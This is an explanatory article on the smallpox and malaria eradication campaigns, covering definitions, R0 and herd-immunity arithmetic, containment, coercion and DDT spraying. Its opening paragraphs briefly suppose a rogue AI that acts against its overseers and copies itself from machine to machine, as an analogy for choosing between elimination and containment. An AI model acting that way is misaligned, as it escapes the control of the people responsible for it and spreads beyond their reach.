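# Eradication versus control: the campaigns against smallpox and malaria, and the choice between eliminating and containing a rogue AI

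## What is the difference between controlling a disease and eradicating it?

Controlling an infectious disease means reducing it to a level people will accept and keeping it there through continued effort. Eradicating it means ending the infection everywhere in the world, permanently, so that the effort can stop. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, led campaigns to eradicate several diseases, including malaria from 1955 and smallpox from 1959. According to WHO, the last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Malaria remains common, and WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024.

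A similar choice could arise over a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and is outside their control. If such a system copied itself from machine to machine, its opponents would have to choose between trying to eliminate every copy and limiting its spread and harm for as long as any copy survived. Public health officials have faced this kind of decision for more than a century, and much of the early confusion was about what "control" and "eradication" meant.

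### The two diseases

The variola virus causes smallpox and passes directly between people. According to *Protecting the Herd*, they catch it by breathing in respiratory droplets or getting infected material on mucous membranes, such as the lining of the nose and mouth. They feel well for the first week or two. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics of smallpox* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) puts the average delay between infection and illness at 12.5 days, based on 131 patients who were exposed for only one day. Patients then develop a high fever, exhaustion and back pain, followed two or three days later by a rash of fluid-filled bumps that turn to pus and crust over. The disease killed around 30 per cent of unvaccinated patients, according to Live Science's *Smallpox*, and left many survivors scarred and some blind. A milder form,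 variola minor, killed 1 per cent or fewer.

Smallpox patients mostly infected others when they were plainly ill. Nishiura and colleagues used historical records of who caught the disease from whom to calculate that only 2.7 per cent of transmissions happened before the fever began, and 61.8 per cent between the third and fifth days after it began.

Malaria is caused by *Plasmodium*, a single-celled parasite that people do not ordinarily catch directly from each other. A female *Anopheles* mosquito takes in parasites when she bites an infected person. The parasites develop inside her over a number of days, and if she lives long enough, she passes them on when she bites someone else. Transmission therefore requires both mosquitoes and humans. Infected people can be hard to identify, because an infection may produce no symptoms for long periods and still contribute to transmission (WHO 2025,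 glossary of malaria terms).

### Five levels of success

By the 1990s "eradication" had several incompatible definitions. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists four from the technical literature, ranging from the end of transmission within a specified area to the extinction of the agent. A health service could meet the loosest definition by ending transmission on one island, but to meet the strictest it would have to destroy every remaining sample of the agent, including those in laboratories.

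In March 1997, participants in a workshop at Dahlem, a district of Berlin, tried to define the difference by sorting public health goals into five levels. The levels depend on whether the target is the disease or the infection that causes it, how far the number of cases must fall, over what area, and whether the measures must continue afterwards.

| Level | What it means | Where | Must measures continue? | Example given in 1997 |
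|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | New cases of the disease fall to zero | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | New infections with the agent fall to zero | A defined area | Yes, to prevent transmission from starting again | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | New infections fall to zero permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
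| Extinction | The agent no longer exists | Nature and laboratories | No | None |

Two examples show the difference between the two kinds of elimination. A country that protects all its newborn babies from tetanus has eliminated a disease, but the bacteria that cause it still live in the soil. With measles, a region can go further and stop the virus from circulating, but travellers may bring it back. Miller, Barrett and Henderson report in *Control and Eradication* that vaccination campaigns in the Americas interrupted measles transmission on several occasions, and imported cases restarted it. That is why the entry in the fourth column is "yes".

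What a health service has to count also depends on whether it is targeting the disease or the infection. WHO defines a "malaria case" in a control programme as a confirmed infection in somebody who is ill. In a country that is trying to eliminate malaria, or has already done so, any confirmed infection is a case, with or without symptoms. A control programme can overlook a healthy carrier, but an elimination programme can't, because that carrier may be the source of the next outbreak.

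Control and eradication also require different commitments. Miller and colleagues point out that control is a matter of degree: a government can choose how much it wants, and has to pay for that level every year. Eradication is all or nothing. A campaign that removes 99 per cent of an infection has achieved very good control, but the yearly spending continues. Removing the last 1 per cent takes a large extra effort, which is worth considering because most of the spending can then end. Not every disease can be eradicated, and the Dahlem participants named three indicators of whether it is feasible: an effective intervention, a practical diagnostic test, and an agent that cannot do without human hosts.

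In June 1998 a small group met in Atlanta after a further conference and proposed dropping the term "elimination". Their *Post-Conference Small Group Report* (Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues, 1998) suggested speaking instead of degrees of control, leading where feasible to eradication, which could now be regional. The group argued that the distinction between elimination and eradication was hard to convey, that the two words are synonyms in many languages, and that officials had begun to speak of "elimination of the disease as a public health problem", which need not mean zero cases. Participants at Dahlem had already objected that "regional eradication" is a contradiction in terms.

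The objection has some merit. Under the 1998 definition, a region that had eradicated a disease could stop its control measures only once there was no risk of importing it. "Eradication" would then describe both a country that must keep vaccinating and a world that can stop, and that is the difference a finance minister most needs to know about. WHO has kept both "elimination" and "eradication". *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) quotes its wording for malaria, in which elimination means interrupting local transmission of a specified parasite in a defined area, and eradication means permanently reducing infection with all the human malaria parasites to zero worldwide.

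In older documents, "eradication" can mean what is now called elimination. When WHO's experts planned the malaria campaign in 1956, they described eradication as a time-limited campaign that ends transmission and removes the reservoir of infective cases so thoroughly that, when it finishes, "there is no resumption of transmission" (quoted in Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011, *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*). This definition did not require the whole world to be free of malaria, so a country that "eradicated" the disease in 1960 had, in present terms, eliminated it.

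### Why an infection spreads or dies out

The difference between these levels is based on simple arithmetic. Epidemiologists start with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes when nobody is immune and nothing is done to stop the spread. Nishiura and colleagues illustrate it with a model that Theophil Lotz devised in the late nineteenth century. If R0 is 2, one case leads to 2, those to 4, and those to 8. In general, *a* cases lead to *a* × R0 in the next generation and *a* × R0ⁿ after *n* generations, at least early on, before there are too few people left to infect for this growth to continue.

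Now suppose that a share *v* of the population is immune. Some of the people whom each case would have infected no longer catch the disease, and the average number of new infections per case falls to (1 − *v*) × R0. If that number is above one, the outbreak grows. At exactly one it holds steady, each case merely replacing itself. Below one, every generation is smaller than the last, and since there is no such thing as a fraction of a patient, the chain eventually breaks. Setting (1 − *v*) × R0 below one and rearranging gives the immunity threshold:

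*v* > 1 − 1/R0

*Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* (Fine, 2024) reaches the same result without algebra. If R0 is 5, each infectious person would pass the infection to five others if all were susceptible. For only one of the five to catch it, the other four, or 80 per cent, must be immune. The formula gives the same figure, 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

The further immunity rises above the threshold, the faster an outbreak dies out. With an R0 of 5 and 90 per cent of people immune, each case causes half a new one on average, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases takes about ten generations to shrink to one. With 84 per cent immune, the average is 0.8 and the same decline takes about 31 generations. A generation of smallpox lasted a little over two weeks, so the first decline would take five or six months and the second nearly a year and a half. The slower decline leaves more time for travellers and newborn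 children to give the virus new chances to spread.

For smallpox itself the published estimates of R0 vary, and the reasons are instructive. Nishiura and colleagues collected several:

- 3.5 to 6.0, from outbreaks in Europe and the United States between the eighteenth and twentieth centuries;
- 6.7, from seventeenth-century Paris;
- 6.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.1, from an outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria, in 1967;
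- 1.1, from an earlier analysis of the same Nigerian outbreak.

The last figure would make smallpox barely contagious. Nishiura and colleagues call it a gross underestimate because the analysis assumed that nobody in Abakaliki was immune at the start. Some people were, and their immunity slowed the spread, making the virus look less infectious than it is. Estimates can also be too high. Gani and Leach's 2001 study, reported in CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12 more*, traced estimates of 10 to 20 to outbreaks with unusually high transmission. A range of roughly 3.5 to 7 is therefore reasonable, which puts the threshold between about 71 and 86 per cent.

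These percentages are the share of people who must be immune, which is lower than the share who must be vaccinated because no vaccine protects everyone who receives it. If a vaccine works in 85 per cent of recipients, reaching 80 per cent immunity requires vaccinating about 94 per cent of the population. Fine adds that the formula assumes immunity never wanes and people mix at random, whereas the unvaccinated often live near one another. He therefore thinks simple thresholds typically understate the immunity needed. India, for example, reached a goal of vaccinating 80 per cent of its people in 1973 but, by the count in *Herd immunity*, still had 88,114 cases of smallpox that year. Transmission persisted especially where people lived close together.

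The R0 of a germ also varies with local conditions. Polio spreads largely through faecal contamination, and Fine cites R0 estimates of about 4 in wealthy countries and up to 30 in poor populations with bad sanitation. These give herd immunity thresholds of about 75 and 97 per cent. A level of vaccination that eliminates polio in one country may therefore fail in another, so success in a favourable region is weak evidence that eradication will work everywhere.

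Immunity is only one way to lower the number of new infections per case. Nishiura and colleagues calculate that if an average smallpox patient infected six people, and health workers isolated every patient completely before the rash appeared, only the 23.8 per cent of transmissions that occur before isolation would remain. Each patient would then infect about 1.4 others, few enough that tracing patients' contacts, or a modest amount of vaccination, could bring that number below one. Malaria had no approved vaccine until 2021, so the campaign of the 1950s had to rely chiefly on killing mosquitoes before they could pass the parasite on. To succeed, it also had to ensure that each human case led, by way of mosquitoes, to fewer than one more.

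Elimination is never finished, because measures against a disease keep the average number of people each case infects below one only while they last. If a country stops them and its people lose their protection, the average rises back towards R0, and a single imported case can start an epidemic. After eradication the average would rise in the same way, but there would be no cases left in nature to start an epidemic.

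### The two campaigns in dates

The smallpox and malaria campaigns overlapped for a decade, and both answered to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting at which WHO's member states set its policy. The smallpox dates below come mainly from Miller and colleagues, including D. A. Henderson, who directed the WHO smallpox campaign. The malaria dates up to 1969 come from Nájera and colleagues, and the date of the later revival of interest in eradicating malaria comes from *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*.

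| Year | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | WHO's first director-general, Brock Chisholm, urges the Assembly to attempt eradication; a number of countries object | |
| 1955 | | The Assembly, meeting in Mexico, approves the Global Malaria Eradication Programme |
| 1956 | | WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria designs the campaign |
| 1958 | The Soviet Union proposes eradication to the Assembly | |
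| 1959 | The Assembly adopts the goal unanimously | |
| 1963 | | The United States ends its contributions to WHO's special malaria account, more than 85 per cent of the total |
| 1967 | WHO launches an intensified programme, aiming to finish within ten years | The Assembly asks for a re-examination of the global strategy |
| 1968–69 | | Malaria returns to Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) in a large epidemic |
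| 1969 | | The Assembly endorses control where eradication does not yet seem feasible, and keeps eradication as the ultimate goal |
| 1977 | Doctors diagnose the last natural case on 26 October in Merka, Somalia | |
| 1979 | Independent experts certify eradication | |
| 1980 | WHO declares smallpox eradicated | |
| Late 2000s | | Interest in worldwide eradication revives |

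## How did the smallpox campaign end transmission?

The campaign against smallpox made little progress in its first eight years. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Assembly in 1958. His country had already shown that a large territory could get rid of the disease. The Soviet Union made vaccination compulsory in 1919 and eliminated smallpox by 1936, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. A WHO report of 1959 suggested that vaccinating 80 per cent of people in the affected areas would eliminate it worldwide within four or five years. Governments had to provide most of the money and staff. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the cost of vaccinating everyone in the affected areas at about $98 million, and actual spending in the early 1960s at about $0.5 million a year. For several years, only a medical officer and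 a secretary worked full time on smallpox at WHO's headquarters.

Larger sums came through a measles programme. By July 1965 the United States had agreed to support measles vaccination in 11 countries of western and central Africa. Staff at its Communicable Disease Center (CDC, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) thought the plan unsound, as *Smallpox and Its Eradication* explains in its chapter *Western and Central Africa*. The vaccine cost more than a dollar a dose, which governments there could not afford once American aid ended, and measles would return to its old level within three or four years as more children were born. The CDC could not cancel the promise, so D. A. Henderson and his colleagues proposed adding smallpox vaccination. A region that eliminated smallpox would then have to deal only with occasional imported cases. Henderson, who had in effect argued for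 elimination over control, moved to Geneva in 1966 to run WHO's smallpox campaign.

American support helped persuade the Assembly to back an Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, which started on 1 January 1967. According to the obituary *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), the resolution barely passed because of worries that the programme would fail, cost member states more and compete with the malaria campaign.

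### Cases, money and staff in 1967

At the start of 1967 smallpox was endemic in 31 countries or territories, meaning that it kept circulating there without fresh importations. This count comes from *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988). The countries formed four zones, which were Brazil, Indonesia, Africa south of the Sahara, and a belt of southern Asia from Afghanistan to East Pakistan (now Bangladesh). The zones were far enough apart that one cleared of smallpox was unlikely to be reinfected from another. WHO could therefore concentrate first on the two smaller zones, Brazil and Indonesia, and move resources to the others later.

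Governments reported 131,776 smallpox cases in 1967. Field staff came to believe that only about one case in 100 was reported, which would put the true number near 13 million. The Center for Global Development estimates 10 to 15 million cases and 1.5 to 2 million deaths a year.

From 1967 to 1979 the campaign cost about $23 million a year. The countries with smallpox paid roughly $200 million of the total, and international donors paid $98 million, about twice the $48.5 million that WHO had forecast. Donors did not become noticeably more generous as eradication approached. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that WHO had no money to support the Ethiopian programme beyond April or May, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*.

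The Geneva office had at most ten people, including secretaries. More than 700 international staff from 73 countries worked in the field, for three months to several years. The total workforce was more than 150,000, according to Henderson's obituary, so the campaign depended overwhelmingly on national health workers and local recruits.

### Why vaccinating most people was not enough

The campaign had good tools but first had to improve their quality. Breman (2021), who worked on the campaign in Guinea and what is now Burkina Faso, reports in *Smallpox Eradication* that liquid vaccine spoiled in the heat and that fewer than half of the vaccinations with it succeeded in parts of Africa. Freeze-dried vaccine, a powder that health workers mixed with liquid before use, did not depend on refrigeration. Manufacturers had known how to make it since the early 1950s, but in 1967 less than 10 per cent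 of the vaccine in use was of good quality. WHO arranged for laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands to test batches and helped the affected countries produce their own vaccine.

The bifurcated needle, invented by Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories, holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs. A vaccinator pricks the skin with it several times. With this needle, each vial could vaccinate four times as many people. The needle cost half a US cent, and vaccinators could reuse it hundreds of times after boiling or flaming it. A villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes. The main alternative was the jet injector, a gun that forced vaccine into the skin under pressure. Teams in Guinea used it to vaccinate about 2,000 people a day, but the gun needed maintenance and worked only where crowds could gather. The CDC considered it unsuitable for house-to-house vaccination.

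None of this solved the problem of the people vaccinators missed. According to Cohen, a 1969 survey in Central Java found that more than 95 per cent of the province's 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the unvaccinated. Five per cent of 23 million is more than a million people, enough to keep the virus spreading if they live close together.

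Quotas made the gaps worse. Vaccinators in India could meet their targets by vaccinating the same schoolchildren several times, while children who did not attend school went without. In 1964 WHO's experts responded to the continued outbreaks by asking for 100 per cent coverage, which no country was likely to achieve. Smallpox also seems to have spread more readily in denser populations, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, so the share of people who had to be immune was probably highest in the slums and crowded districts where officials knew least about how many people lived there.

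### The outbreaks in eastern Nigeria

The alternative arose because vehicles and supplies were late. In early December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor and missionary working for the CDC, was training staff in Nigeria's Eastern Region while he waited for them. When a missionary told him of smallpox in a village, Foege and two colleagues borrowed transport and vaccinated people there and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network helped them find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, and vaccinating household and village contacts stopped both within three weeks.

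The team had expected many more outbreaks in the area but found no others. The first patient had come from the Northern Region five months earlier, and the disease had since spread slowly south, sometimes through four successive rounds of infection within a single family compound. Few people living away from the roads had received the vaccine since 1950, so smallpox should have been widespread if it spread as fast as the textbooks claimed.

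Foege's team next arranged weekly radio reports from clinics and missions. The reports showed that most cases were along the region's northern edge, so the team concentrated its vaccine there and vaccinated 46,500 people in a week in and around the city of Abakaliki. By May 1967 it had documented 754 cases and 180 deaths. In June, just after the region seceded from Nigeria as Biafra, staff vaccinated people in and around Enugu, the last known focus of infection. Transmission appeared to have ended after six months, during which staff had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million inhabitants, about 6 per cent.

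An outbreak in Abakaliki was also evidence against the older method. The city had 33 cases shortly after an independent survey found that a mass campaign had effectively protected 88 per cent of its people, according to Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*. Lane, who took part in the CDC's smallpox work, writes that the disease spread slowly because patients infected mainly people who had spent a long time face to face with them, usually in the same household. Most patients were also too ill to travel by the time they infected others. In one hospital, researchers who set out plates of culture medium around patients' beds detected the virus only within six feet.

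### Why a few vaccinations can stop an outbreak

Suppose again that R0 is 5. A mass campaign then has to make more than 80 per cent of the whole population immune. A containment team has to protect the same share of the people one patient would otherwise infect, and can do so by vaccinating perhaps a few dozen contacts. Vaccination within about three days of exposure can also prevent illness in people who have already caught the virus.

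If the team reaches 90 per cent of the contacts in time, and the vaccine works in 95 per cent of the people it reaches, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of all contacts are protected. The patient then infects an average of 5 × 0.145, or about 0.73, people. A hundred cases lead to 73, those lead to 53, and the tenth generation has only about four.

Many teams were slower than this. A team that reaches half the contacts in time protects 47.5 per cent of them, leaving about 2.6 new infections per case, and the outbreak grows. Now add isolation. If it prevents half of the remaining infections, the number falls to 1.3, which is still too many. But if 40 per cent of the people around the patient are already immune, from earlier vaccination or from surviving smallpox, it falls to 0.79, and the outbreak shrinks. As a rough formula:

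new infections per case = R0 × (1 − *v*) × (1 − *i*) × (1 − *c*)

As before, *v* is the share of people already immune; *i* is the share of transmission that isolation prevents, and *c* is the share of susceptible contacts whom the team protects. The formula treats the three as independent, which is only approximately right. In the example, immunity, isolation and contact vaccination would each fail alone, leaving between 2.5 and 3 new infections per case, but they succeed together because their effects multiply.

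### West and central Africa, 1968–70

In June 1968 Foege proposed that the whole regional programme make finding and containing outbreaks its first priority. He wanted to begin in September and October, when smallpox was at its seasonal low, because chains of infection stopped then could not contribute to the following spring's epidemics. All the countries except Nigeria adopted the plan in July.

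Staff stopped waiting for doctors to report cases and began asking in markets and schools. They found that village leaders knew far more about local illness than the medical services did. In nine countries, active searching found 5 per cent of known cases in the first half of 1968 and about two-thirds in October and November. The monthly total rose at first, as searchers found hidden cases, and then fell from 265 in October to 140 in December. Lane compares the figures with monthly averages from 1960–67 and finds a steep fall even after allowing for the season. By September 1969 Nigeria was the only country not yet known to have interrupted transmission, and it seemed to have done so too, since nobody had found a case there since July.

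Staff scheduled a celebration for the end of March 1970. On 21 March, while they were preparing to leave for it, and after more than six months without a reported case, a 14-year-old girl entered hospital in the northern Nigerian city of Kaduna with unmistakable smallpox. She had come from Amayo, a town of 1,400 people about 400 kilometres away, where searchers found 48 more cases. The lack of reports had not been proof of elimination. Smallpox had been circulating in the area since early 1969, mostly in communities of up to 300 people, and families had hidden the patients. Vaccinators had passed through, but their coverage was poor, and in some outlying parts of the nearby city of Ilorin only 35 per cent of people had a vaccination scar. Teams vaccinated house to house, set up road-blocks and searched village by village, and they found the region's last case in May.

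### The searches in India and Bangladesh

By September 1973 smallpox remained endemic in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. Simple containment had worked in parts of each country. The Indian state of Gujarat, which had been reporting a tenth of the world's cases, stopped transmission within a year, in 1971. East Pakistan had stopped transmission in 1970, but during the civil war of 1971 some 10 million people fled to India, where smallpox broke out in the refugee camps. Refugees returning to the new state of Bangladesh early in 1972 brought the virus back with them.

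Northern India was harder still because the population was dense, local health staff often suppressed reports of cases, and infected people travelled a long way. Investigators identified the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974–75. Of these, 18 per cent came from outside the state, whereas in Ethiopia only 2 per cent came from outside the region. *The improbable victory over smallpox holds lessons for health threats in 2024*, from The Public's Radio, recounts that Mahendra Dutta was among those who told India's policymakers that mass vaccination was not working.

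Indian and WHO staff mobilised the country's health workers for week-long searches of every village in the worst-affected states. The first search, in October 1973, found more than 10,000 cases. Supervisors reported that their workers had visited 90 per cent of villages, but independent teams found that the workers had visited fewer than half. From then on, assessors checked a sample of places after each search, and workers had to search the whole area again if coverage fell below a set standard.

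The scale of this work was unusual. More than 130,000 people eventually took part in searches of 575,721 villages and 2,641 cities, according to the University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic*, and each national search used about eight tonnes of paper forms. In May 1974 India still recorded nearly 50,000 cases. Workers were finding outbreaks faster than they could contain them, and outbreaks that they thought they had contained were spreading. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*'s *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* describes the stricter procedure that staff developed from that summer onwards:

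1. Report. Search workers went from house to house with a picture of a smallpox patient, asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash, and announced a reward for reporting a case. In India this rose from 50 rupees to 100 during 1974, when some labourers earned 10 rupees a day or less. Health workers at first kept quiet about the reward in the hope of claiming it themselves, so the authorities created a second one for them.
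2. Confirm. The worker alerted a supervisor or the nearest health unit. A team then checked the diagnosis, since chickenpox could look similar, and worked out when each patient had fallen ill and who had infected whom.
3. Isolate. Patients stayed at home, because so many people caught smallpox in hospital that staff spoke of "smallpox transmission hospitals". Four hired guards took turns at the one open door, with the others nailed shut. They fetched food, water and firewood, and vaccinated every visitor. If a supervisor found the house unguarded, all four lost their pay.
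4. List contacts. Workers numbered the houses and wrote down the name of everyone in the village before they began vaccinating. This made it harder for families to hide people who did not want the vaccine.
5. Vaccinate. The team took one to three days over the village and stayed overnight to catch those who were away during the day. Others worked through everything within eight to ten kilometres, which in crowded districts could mean contacting 10,000 people or more.
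6. Search again. A vaccinator remained for 28 days after the last patient fell ill, and later for 42. The outbreak came off the active list only after a final search of the area.

Staff began to measure progress mainly by how fast outbreaks ended, rather than by the number of vaccinations. If containment worked, nobody would fall ill more than 20 days after it began, because anyone infected earlier would already have shown symptoms. In India, between 25 and 30 per cent of outbreaks missed this standard in 1974, but only 5 per cent did in 1975. India's last smallpox patient developed a rash on 24 May 1975, according to Brilliant's *Management of Smallpox Eradication in India*.

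Bangladesh came closer to failure. It had only 78 known outbreaks in October 1974, but floods and famine then displaced hundreds of thousands of people. By mid-May 1975 there were 1,280 outbreaks. The government put 12,000 people to work on eradication full time, and Sweden and other countries sent emergency money. In August the assassination of the president interrupted the work, and officials feared a civil war and another flight of refugees. The country stayed calm, and its last case, also the world's last natural case of the severe form of smallpox, occurred on 16 October. In the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson later said of the whole programme that "success hung in the balance on many occasions".

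### Ethiopia and Somalia

Ethiopia reported 722 smallpox cases in 1970. The next year a new programme with fewer than 80 staff found 26,329. People lived scattered over rugged highlands, and fighting put much of the population out of reach. The virus there was variola minor, a mild form that survived partly because patients could walk about and work, and saw little reason to accept isolation. Some agreed once staff offered them new clothes on recovery. By the start of 1976 only 66 villages were known to be infected.

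Nomads then carried the virus across the Ogaden desert into Somalia, where the authorities at first suppressed reports. Teams travelled with nomadic groups for weeks, and a reward brought in more information than house-to-house searches. The public reported 48 per cent of Somalia's outbreaks in 1977, compared with 8 per cent in India. More than 3,000 people caught smallpox before containment succeeded. The last natural case, in October 1977, was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital worker who had never been vaccinated. The programme had overrun its ten-year target by less than ten months, and teams searched for two more years before eradication was formally certified.

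### How much credit belongs to mass vaccination?

Many participants in the campaign credit its success mainly to containment. Lane notes that in Sierra Leone, which had the highest reported incidence in Africa in 1967, seven of the 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to begin there. Mali eliminated the disease with only 51 per cent of its people vaccinated. Lane also describes an accidental experiment in West Java, where one district used containment alone, another combined it with mass vaccination, and a third vaccinated first and then used containment. The results convinced Indonesian officials that containment was superior, although three districts are a small sample.

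The figures in *Smallpox and Its Eradication* complicate this account. When Foege proposed the new strategy in June 1968, western and central Africa had already vaccinated about 40 million people, some 35 per cent of the population, and reported cases for January to May had fallen from 4,071 to 2,312 in a year. Teams gave more vaccinations per week during the containment drive than before it, and gave 33 million in 1969. Nigeria, which chose to finish its mass campaign first, saw reported cases drop from 4,753 in 1967 to 203 in 1969. Even in the Eastern Region, teams gave most of the 750,000 vaccinations in area-wide campaigns in places with smallpox, rather than in narrow rings around patients. The CDC believes that the campaign in Enugu removed the region's last stronghold of the disease, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Nigeria and West Africa*.

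The two methods are therefore hard to separate, because the formula multiplies their effects. Existing immunity makes each outbreak smaller and gives a slow or careless team more room for error. Early teams in Africa often did a cursory job of vaccinating contacts, and that was usually enough. Eastern Nigeria and Sierra Leone are good evidence that containment could work where immunity was low, at least in places where smallpox spread slowly. Northern India shows that cursory containment could fail even where immunity was high. Most likely, mass vaccination reduced smallpox to a level at which containment was manageable in many countries, and containment then ended transmission, which more mass vaccination probably would not have done.

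A related argument broke out in 2002, when American officials were planning how to respond to a smallpox attack. Kaplan and colleagues built a mathematical model in which mass vaccination outperformed containment. Lane objects that they assumed teams would find only half of all contacts and that patients would infect others before showing symptoms. He says neither assumption matches field experience, and cites eight other modelling papers, with assumptions closer to the historical record, that favour containment in nearly every scenario. Lane has the stronger case on the timing of infection, since smallpox rarely spread before the fever began. It is much less certain how many contacts a team would find in a modern city.

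### Vaccination by force

Some of the campaign's workers used coercion. According to the Nepali Times article *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, the historian Paul Greenough found that staff in India and Bangladesh sometimes used heavy-handed methods. In Bihar in 1975, health officials and police drove to a tribal family's house at midnight, broke down the door, held down the people inside and vaccinated them. Another historian, Packard, observed that aid workers tended to feel entitled to do whatever their mission required and to disregard local law and custom. The same article says that forced vaccination was not common in South Asia or elsewhere. Greenough's examples show that it happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

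Traditional rulers in northern Nigeria also made pressure official policy by decreeing a fine for anyone who refused vaccination. Coverage there was substantially higher than in the rest of the country. One programme officer remarked that health educators had to persuade only the emirs in the north, but everybody in the south.

In their published accounts, participants answer the criticism mostly by implication. Henderson and his co-authors describe the nailed doors, the guards and the lists that made it harder to hide, and present them as remedies for outbreaks that milder measures had failed to stop. They also stress what the programme provided in return, such as food for isolated patients and pay for guards. Lane argues that teams came back at night because they had to reach every contact, but he adds that contacts were easy to find once they understood that the vaccine might save them.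 These arguments support persistence and isolating the sick, but they do not justify holding people down. Families that had no contact with a patient would have had an especially strong complaint.

Compulsion could also hinder the campaign. In West Africa, many communities hid patients because they regarded forced removal to a smallpox hospital as a death sentence. Teams got better cooperation after they switched to isolating patients at home. During the search around Amayo in 1970, a village chief denied knowing of any smallpox until his granddaughter walked out of the house covered in the rash. He had kept the outbreaks secret because he feared losing his position if he was caught hiding cases. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, concludes from the South Asian record that communities influenced the form and length of such campaigns.

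## How was the malaria campaign meant to work?

The Global Malaria Eradication Programme targeted mosquitoes because malaria, unlike smallpox, has no distinctive rash that teams could show villagers in a picture to find cases. Its staff would coat the inside walls of every house in a malarious area with insecticide to kill the mosquitoes that rested there. The parasites already in people were expected to die out within a few years, and spraying could then stop.

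### What DDT changed

In the 1930s health workers killed mosquitoes indoors with pyrethrum, an insecticide made from chrysanthemum flowers. According to Nájera and colleagues, its use was limited because it wore off so fast that they had to spray every week. DDT, whose effect on insects chemists discovered in 1939, stays active on a wall for months, so one or two rounds of spraying a year were enough. This method, called indoor residual spraying, made it practical to protect large rural areas.

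In 1955, Iran's teams sprayed 16,106 villages once each, mostly with DDT at two grams per square metre, according to WHO's *Report on the Advisory Meeting on Malaria Eradication* (1956). Spraying the same villages weekly over a six-month season would have required more than 400,000 visits.

Early results also suggested that spraying could be temporary. DDT spraying in Sardinia between 1946 and 1950 interrupted transmission, and the United States had eliminated malaria by 1951, as *Global Fight against Malaria* recounts. Several national programmes found that malaria did not necessarily return when they stopped spraying. The mosquitoes came back, but if nobody nearby carried the parasite, they had nothing to transmit. Iran therefore stopped spraying in 300 villages in 1954 and 1,200 in 1955, and watched for new cases instead.

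These results were real, but they came from a narrow range of conditions, and Nájera and colleagues call the campaign's design an exaggerated extrapolation from them. A year or two without malaria in an Iranian village is also weak evidence for that design if teams are still spraying the surrounding districts.

Greece supplied much of the practical model for the campaign, according to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*. Greece was also where mosquitoes first showed resistance to DDT, in 1951. When delegates from six Middle Eastern countries met in Athens in June 1956 to discuss their eradication plans, their Greek hosts offered to take them to villages in the south where resistance had been reported.

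### Why killing adult mosquitoes matters so much

The theory behind the campaign came from George Macdonald, a British malariologist. Ronald Ross had shown decades earlier that malaria would die out if mosquitoes became scarce enough, even if some survived, and he had concentrated on destroying larvae in water. Macdonald argued in 1952 that shortening the lives of adult mosquitoes would achieve far more than killing larvae, and he made the argument again in 1956 in support of eradication with DDT (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012, *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*).

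His argument depends on the time the parasite takes to develop inside the mosquito, which is ten days or more. Many mosquitoes die sooner, so a modest rise in the daily death rate removes most of the ones old enough to transmit malaria.

WHO entomologists later gave the name vectorial capacity to the number of potentially infectious bites that eventually arise from the mosquitoes biting one infectious person on one day. The classical formula, which Brady, Godfray and colleagues (2016), in *Vectorial capacity and vector control*, set out, is:

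*C* = *m* *a*² *p*ⁿ / (−ln *p*)

- *C* is the vectorial capacity.
- *m* is the number of mosquitoes per person.
- *a* is the average number of times a mosquito bites a human each day.
- *p* is the probability that a mosquito survives one day.
- *n* is the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

An infectious person receives *ma* mosquito bites a day. A share *p*ⁿ of these mosquitoes live long enough to become infectious. The survivors live another 1/(−ln *p*) days on average and bite *a* people a day. Multiplying these quantities gives the formula. The biting rate *a* appears twice because a mosquito has to bite once to pick up the parasite and again to pass it on. For simplicity, the formula assumes that every bite on an infectious person infects the mosquito.

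Suppose that *n* is 10 days and that 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day. Then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, live long enough to become infectious, and they go on biting for an average of 9.5 days. If insecticide cuts daily survival to 70 per cent, only 2.8 per cent live long enough, and they go on biting for an average of 2.8 days. Vectorial capacity falls about 42-fold, because the number of survivors falls about 12-fold and their remaining lifespan falls about 3.4-fold.

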